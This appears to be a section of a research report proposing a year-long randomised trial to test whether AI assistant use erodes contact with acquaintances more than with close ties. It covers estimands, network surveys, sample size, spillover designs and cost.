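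### When a signal becomes a target

Any of these signals could become useless if a company rewarded its staff for improving it or trained its assistant to do so, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An assistant trained to suggest talking to other people more often could end every reply with "you could also ask a friend". The rate of such suggestions would approach 100%, but users would learn to skip the line and would not contact anyone because of it.

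The question about what users would otherwise have done can be distorted in subtler ways. A team under pressure to report fewer lost conversations could ask it mainly after coding sessions, or list "searched the web" as the first answer. This could happen without dishonesty, because a team that tries several versions of a survey may keep the one with the most reassuring results.

A company could reduce the risk by assigning the measurement to a team separate from the people who build the product. That team could fix the wording and sampling in advance, and the company could keep the results out of training and bonus decisions. It could also occasionally check the signal against something the assistant cannot directly influence, such as how many people a random sample of users had spoken to that week. If suggestions to ask a friend doubled while that number stayed the same, the company would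 have reason to stop treating the suggestions as a sign of success.

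## A study that could tell acquaintances from close ties

Company usage data show what people ask an assistant but not whom they have stopped asking. The trials of 2025 and 2026 measured how much people socialised, but not with which kinds of people. To find out which relationships lose contact, researchers could run a year-long trial in which participants list people they know, label each as close or not, and report on the same people several times. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a trial separately.

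### The quantity to estimate

Suppose someone is in touch with 5 close friends and relatives and 30 acquaintances, then loses touch with 1 close tie and 6 acquaintances. They have lost six times as many acquaintances as close ties, but 20% of each group. Most of the people anyone knows are acquaintances, so even if an assistant made every tie equally likely to end, most of the lost ties would be with acquaintances. Counting lost ties would therefore make the assistant seem to affect acquaintances more than close ties.

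Researchers should instead estimate

percentage change in contact with acquaintances − percentage change in contact with close ties

Each percentage is the change that assistant use causes. Researchers compare people who use an assistant as usual with similar people who use it less, then divide the difference between the groups' averages by the average of the group that uses it less. In the example, the result is −20 − (−20) = 0. If the person had lost the six acquaintances but nobody close, it would be −20 points.

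Some participants will have had no contact with one kind of tie, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every count before taking logarithms and reading the result as a percentage. In the example, adding one turns the fall from 5 to 4 into one from 6 to 5 (17%), and the fall from 30 to 24 into one from 31 to 25 (19%), so two losses of 20% look unequal.

The error can be much larger if the assistant changes how many people have no contact at all. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that the estimate then depends on the units, so contacts per week and contacts per year give different estimates. They reran the analyses in papers from a leading economics journal that had used a similar method. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size. One alternative they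 give is to divide the difference between the groups' averages by the comparison group's average. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, can estimate this ratio even when some counts are zero. People with many contacts then influence the result more than people with few.

Researchers should calculate the quantity twice, once using the number of people contacted and once using the number of days with contact. The second calculation is needed because few people stop speaking to a close friend or relative altogether. If Ruth calls a close friend every two months instead of every week, only the count of days will show it.

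### Listing and labelling people at the start

Each participant first lists about 40 people they have been in touch with in the past year. An HIV-prevention trial in Uganda, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Game Changers, a Social Network Intervention*, used a prompt that reaches beyond close friends. Interviewers asked for 20 names, mentioned neighbours, storekeepers and ministers as examples, and told participants to start with the most important people and "work outward". A study of acquaintances should leave out the end of the prompt, which limited the list to people who were important to the participant.

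Researchers could draw the other 20 names at random from the participant's phone contacts, after the participant removes businesses and strangers. Burke and Kraut did something similar with Facebook friends. A random draw could include Owen's former colleague, whom he might not think of outside tax season. It would miss Farida, whose number Ana doesn't have, so the first prompt should also ask about places people go every week.

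*Managing Relationship Decay* (2015) is a precedent for long lists. In it, Roberts and Dunbar followed school leavers in an English city for 18 months. The students used their phones and address books to list an average of 52 relatives and friends (range 19 to 132). They rated how close they felt to each person from 1 to 10, said how many days ago they had last been in touch, and marked the people they would turn to in severe distress.

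The trial could use the same questions to label each person on the list. Anyone the participant would turn to with a serious matter is a close tie, and anyone else rated 5 or lower is an acquaintance. Researchers would report friends who fit neither description as a third group, because adding them to either of the others would blur the comparison.

For each person on their list, participants also mark who else on the list that person knows. With 40 people, this takes 40 screens that each show the whole list, instead of 780 questions about separate pairs. Someone who knows nobody else on the list also counts as a bridging tie, whether close or not. This label is approximate because the list leaves out most of the people a participant knows.

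The list cannot show how many people a participant knows in total, so the survey also includes twelve known names and a position generator. A one-week contact diary at the beginning and end checks participants' recall of frequent contacts.

| When | What participants do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | List and label 40 people, answer the known-name and occupation questions | 30 to 50 minutes |
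| Start | Keep a contact diary for a week | 6 to 7 minutes a day |
| 3 and 6 months | Report contact with, and closeness to, each of the 40 people, and add new ones | 15 to 20 minutes |
| 12 months | Repeat the questions from 3 and 6 months, the known names, the occupations and the diary | 20 to 30 minutes, plus the diary |

These times assume that people answer on a screen at 10 to 15 seconds a question. The interviews by Kelly and colleagues in Delhi took about 27 seconds a question. At that pace, the 160 questions about the 40 people would take over an hour, and some participants would need two sessions.

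### Following the same people

At 3, 6 and 12 months, participants see their original list and estimate on how many days they have been in touch with each person since the last survey. Together, the three answers cover the whole year, so they would include a colleague Owen rings every spring.

Participants have to see the list because people forget names. In *Who is dropped and why?*, about 1,000 people named an average of ten contacts in each of two surveys a year apart, and left out about half of the original names the second time. Asked why, they said they had simply forgotten roughly 40% of the missing people. From this and other common answers, such as having had no occasion to be in touch, the researchers concluded that people had probably dropped fewer than 20% of their contacts. Counting every missing name as a lost tie would have given more than twice that figure.

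Researchers would need software that carries names forward from one interview to the next. Network Canvas, a program for network interviews, did not do this when *A Novel Social Network Approach to Measure Intersectional Stigma* described a study in San Diego, so the staff planned to enter the names each participant had given earlier by hand before the next visit. That is manageable for a small study but not for one with thousands of people. The San Diego researchers also planned to ask participants why they had not named someone or had not been in touch with them, which would help distinguish a quarrel from a lapse.

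### Why labels from the end would hide the loss

A cheaper study might ask people only at the end to list their close ties and acquaintances and say when they last spoke to each. Anyone who had lost touch with six acquaintances would probably leave them out and might name six others, so the list would still contain 30 people and the data would not show the loss.

Labels also change. In Roberts and Dunbar's study, 142 friends were in the students' inner circles at the start, and only 69 of them (48.6%) were still there 18 months later. Another 42 of the original friends had moved in from the outer circle, so the inner circle shrank by only 22%, from 142 to 111. The outer circle grew from 627 to 658 as friends who had become less close joined it. A researcher using the labels from the end of the study would have concluded that the students had lost some close friends and gained acquaintances.

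These students were leaving school, and most adults' friendships change more slowly, so the error in a study of assistants would probably be smaller.

### Why the study needs a comparison group

People also gain and lose contacts for reasons unrelated to assistants. In an American panel, *Egocentric Social Network Structure, Health, and Pro-Social Behaviors*, the number of close contacts people named fell 42% of the time between surveys six months apart, rose 31% of the time and stayed the same 27% of the time. People who named many contacts in one survey tended to name fewer in the next, and the same might have happened to HomeNet's sociable families without the internet.

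Turnover also differs by type of tie. *Who is dropped and why?* found that respondents were most likely to drop roommates, coworkers and acquaintances, and to keep immediate relatives. Suppose that in an ordinary year people lose touch with 18% of their acquaintances and 6% of their close ties. A study without a comparison group would then find a loss 12 percentage points larger among acquaintances than among close ties, even if assistants had no effect.

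### What to randomise

The participants are adults who already use an assistant. Before assigning them to groups, researchers sort them by how long they have used one, for example under a year, one to three years, or longer. Zhao and colleagues did the same, and found a larger effect on loneliness among people with older accounts. Sorting keeps the groups balanced, but testing whether long-standing users respond differently takes many more people. Detecting a gap between the effects on two equal halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

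Researchers then ask a random half to use assistants less for a year. Few people would give them up completely for that long, so a browser extension could block them five days a week. The other half could do the same for the first week only, a longer version of the one-day break in the Stanford trial. Some participants will save their questions for the two unblocked days, so the trial will probably underestimate the full effect of using an assistant.

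Long-standing users may have lost touch with some acquaintances before the study began, so the researchers could also ask participants at the start to name up to five people they used to consult but have not spoken to for more than a year. If participants who cut down on AI get back in touch with these dormant ties more often than other participants do, assistants probably played a part in keeping them apart.

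Alternatively, a developer could give a random half of users a version of the assistant that suggests people to ask. After answering a question about planning permission, it might ask whether the user knows anyone nearby who has built an extension. Nobody has to be paid to stop using anything, so a year-long trial is easier to run. However, more contact in the group that gets suggestions would show that a design can prompt people to get in touch, but not that the ordinary assistant had kept them apart. The Japanese phone experiment with reminders had the same limitation.

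The labels are useful in this version too. Without them, a developer could report that suggestions increased contact even if users had only talked more to their partners.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs

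people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or about 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The difference between two tie types is harder to detect than a change in one, because both measures contain random error. If the two outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the study needs 2 − 2*r* times as many people. Sociable people tend to have more contact of both kinds, so *r* is probably above zero, and 0.3 is a reasonable guess.

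Adjusting for scores at the start of the trial reduces the required sample size to 1 − *ρ*² times its unadjusted value, where *ρ* is the correlation between scores at the start and at the end.

| What the trial should detect | Assumptions | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.2 on one outcome | No adjustment for starting scores | 392 |
| An effect of 0.1 on one outcome | No adjustment | 1,570 |
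| A difference of 0.1 between the two tie types | *r* = 0.3, no adjustment | 2,200 |
| The same difference | *r* = 0.3, *ρ* = 0.6 | 1,400 |
| The same difference | *r* = 0.3, *ρ* = 0.5 | 1,650 |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, the middle half lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and the correlations were weaker when assessments were further apart. Those trials used health questionnaires, so the figure for contact with friends could differ. The calculation also requires the correlation for the difference between the two outcomes, and that difference is often less stable than either outcome alone.

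Averaging the answers from 3, 6 and 12 months would reduce random error. If every correlation between time points were 0.6, about 820 people per group would be enough. But a missed yearly phone call may not show up until month 12, so averaging would dilute the losses that are slowest to appear.

In Roberts and Dunbar's study, the average list had 52 people, with a standard deviation of 28, or roughly half the average. If contact with each kind of tie varies about as much, 0.1 standard deviations is about 5% of the average. The trial could then detect, for example, an 8% fall in contact with acquaintances alongside a 3% fall with close ties. If an assistant led people to lose 20% of their acquaintances and none of their close ties, the difference would be 0.4 standard deviations, and about 90 people per group would be enough to detect it. The trial needs a larger sample only because the effects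 after one year are likely to be small.

The Stanford trial enrolled 625 people, and 500 finished. With 250 people in each group, and under the assumptions behind the 1,400 figure, it could reliably have detected only a difference between tie types of about 0.24 or more. Its effects on loneliness and social support were about 0.10. Even if the researchers had asked about acquaintances separately, they probably could not have told whether acquaintances were affected more than close friends.

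The numbers in the table are for people who finish. If 20% drop out, as in the two-week Stanford trial, each group must start with 1,750 people to end with 1,400. In the American panel, 1,809 of the 3,232 people who answered the first survey (56%) answered all three over a year. At that rate, each group would have to start with 2,500.

Imperfect compliance increases the required sample size further. In the Stanford trial, 81% of the people who finished in the 14-day group avoided AI completely. If the other 19% had shown no effect, a true effect of 0.1 would have looked like 0.081, and detecting it would have taken about 2,100 people per group instead of 1,400. Compliance would probably be worse over a year.

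### When friends use assistants too

Either of two people can start a conversation, but a trial like this changes the behaviour of only one of them. Suppose two acquaintances each used to ask the other five questions a year, and assistants now answer two of the five questions each person would have asked.

| | First person asks | Second person asks | Conversations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses an assistant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
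| Both use one | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the first person stops | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If a trial took the assistant away from the first person, researchers would compare 8 conversations with 6 and conclude that assistants had reduced contact by 25%. The real reduction, from 10 to 6, is 40%. Economists and statisticians call this interference, or spillover. It would make the effect look smaller for both types of tie, and would usually make the difference between them look smaller too.

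Researchers can look for spillover by checking whether the effect depends on how many of a participant's contacts use an assistant. Dillon and colleagues tried this with Microsoft's Copilot and found no significant difference between workers who had more close colleagues with the tool and workers who had fewer. But licences were scarce, and even in the half with more such colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. They acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams.

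Giving an assistant to everyone in some workplaces and no one in others deals with spillover more directly. Castro's *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* is a registered study of this kind at a commercial bank in Uganda. It will compare branches that receive a customised AI tool with branches that do not, using logs of the tool's use and data collected from employees to find out which kinds of contact with colleagues and supervisors remain essential.

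A two-step version can measure the spillover. In a randomised saturation design, described in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022), researchers first assign each group a share of its members to treat, then choose those members at random. For example, a third of the offices could have no assistants, a third could give them to half the staff, and a third could give them to everyone. Comparing people without an assistant in half-covered offices with people in offices that have none measures how much contact someone loses because of colleagues' assistants. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends all-or-nothing assignment when the main aim is to avoid bias in the overall effect, and the mixed design when the aim is to separate direct effects from spillover.

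Assigning whole workplaces requires more people, because colleagues resemble one another. If 5% of the variation in contact is between workplaces, and each has 50 participants, the number needed rises by a factor of 3.45, from 1,400 people per group to about 4,800, in 97 workplaces.

Giving assistants to whole workplaces also leaves out people who work elsewhere, which can distort the comparison between tie types. Colleagues all change their habits together, but a participant's former colleague at another firm does not. The trial would therefore capture nearly the whole effect on ties inside the firm but only part of the effect on ties outside it. If most of the participants' close ties were colleagues and most of their acquaintances were elsewhere, assistants would seem to affect acquaintances less than close ties. Researchers can avoid this by comparing close colleagues with distant ones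 inside the same firm and analysing outside ties separately.

Bridging ties are the hardest to protect from spillover because they connect people in different groups, and no practical way of dividing a population would put both ends of every bridging tie in the same group.

### What each prediction would look like in the data

The three rival predictions imply different results. One allows for either little change or more contact, so it takes up the last two rows of the table. The percentages are invented and compare contact among people who use assistants as usual with contact among people who use them less.

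| Prediction | Acquaintances | Close ties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outer network shrinks | −10% | −2% | −8 points |
| Close ties weaken | −2% | −10% | +8 points |
| Little changes | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Contact grows | +5% | +5% | 0 points |

If the outer network shrinks, the change should be hard to see at 3 months and clearer at 12, because participants are in touch with many acquaintances only once or twice a year. Participants might also know people in slightly fewer occupations, while the one-week diaries would hardly change. The labels for bridging ties would show whether the lost acquaintances had connected participants to other circles or, like Dev, knew the participants' close friends.

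If close ties weaken, the first sign should appear in the diaries, where participants would record fewer days of contact with the people they used to consult every week. Their closeness ratings for those friends might start to fall within a few months. The estimated number of people they know would stay the same.

Researchers should always report both percentages, because a difference of zero can mean several things. The person who lost 20% of each kind of tie also has a difference of zero, and so does someone whose contact with both grew equally. The field experiment in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* found more connections among employees after three months. If that happens outside work too, both percentages should be positive.

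With 1,400 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between the loss of acquaintances and the loss of close ties is about 3.5 points either way. If researchers found no difference, they could therefore rule out that the loss of acquaintances was 10 points larger, but not that it was 2 points larger.

Opposite effects on different people could also cancel out in the average. Researchers could check for this by testing whether results vary more among people who use assistants as usual than among those who use them less. Comparing participants by how long they have used assistants would be a first step towards learning who had lost contacts.

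### Cost and cheaper versions

Most of the cost is paying people to use assistants less. The Stanford team paid $40 a week, which would come to $2,080 per person for a year, or $3.6 million for a group of 1,750. The researchers could save money by making the reduced-use group smaller and the comparison group larger. Having 930 people finish in the reduced-use group and 2,800 in the comparison group would give the same precision as 1,400 in each. Allowing for 20% dropout, the payments would fall to about $2.4 million, though the researchers would have to survey about 1,200 more people.

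Recruitment would also be a large task. The Stanford team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to enrol 625. At the same rate, enrolling 3,500 people would mean screening about 44,000.

Ending the trial after three months would cut the payments by three-quarters and still show changes in monthly contact. The researchers could list only acquaintances whom participants had seen in the past month. But they would learn almost nothing about people like Owen's tax colleague.

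Researchers could spend even less, by a wide margin, if they added a question to a trial that someone else is already running. The Stanford participants reported each day how many people they had interacted with. Asking how many of those people they would turn to with a serious matter would have added a few seconds a day. A two-week trial of that size could detect only a large difference between the two groups of contacts, but researchers could combine several such trials that used the same wording.

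Companies could use existing office records, instead of a survey, to tell close colleagues from acquaintances. Dillon and colleagues identified each worker's closest colleagues, seven on average, from emails, meetings and shared documents. Researchers could fix such a list before workers receive an assistant, then compare workers' later contact with the people on it to their contact with everyone else in the firm. The records cover thousands of people and don't depend on memory. However, the list would reflect how often people had worked together, not how close they felt, and would leave out everyone outside the firm.

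The cheapest version would use written scenarios, like those of Chow and colleagues, but some would name a close friend and others an acquaintance, both from the participant's own list. It should include managers as well as other staff, because Chow and colleagues found that relationships with coworkers were more vulnerable among people who did not manage others. The answers would show whether people expect to ask acquaintances less once they have an assistant, but not whether they actually do.

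De Stefano and Oseguera's registered trial will record actual requests for help. It is affordable because it is designed to detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which takes one-sixteenth as many people as detecting an effect of 0.1. However, its participants will have no earlier relationship to lose.
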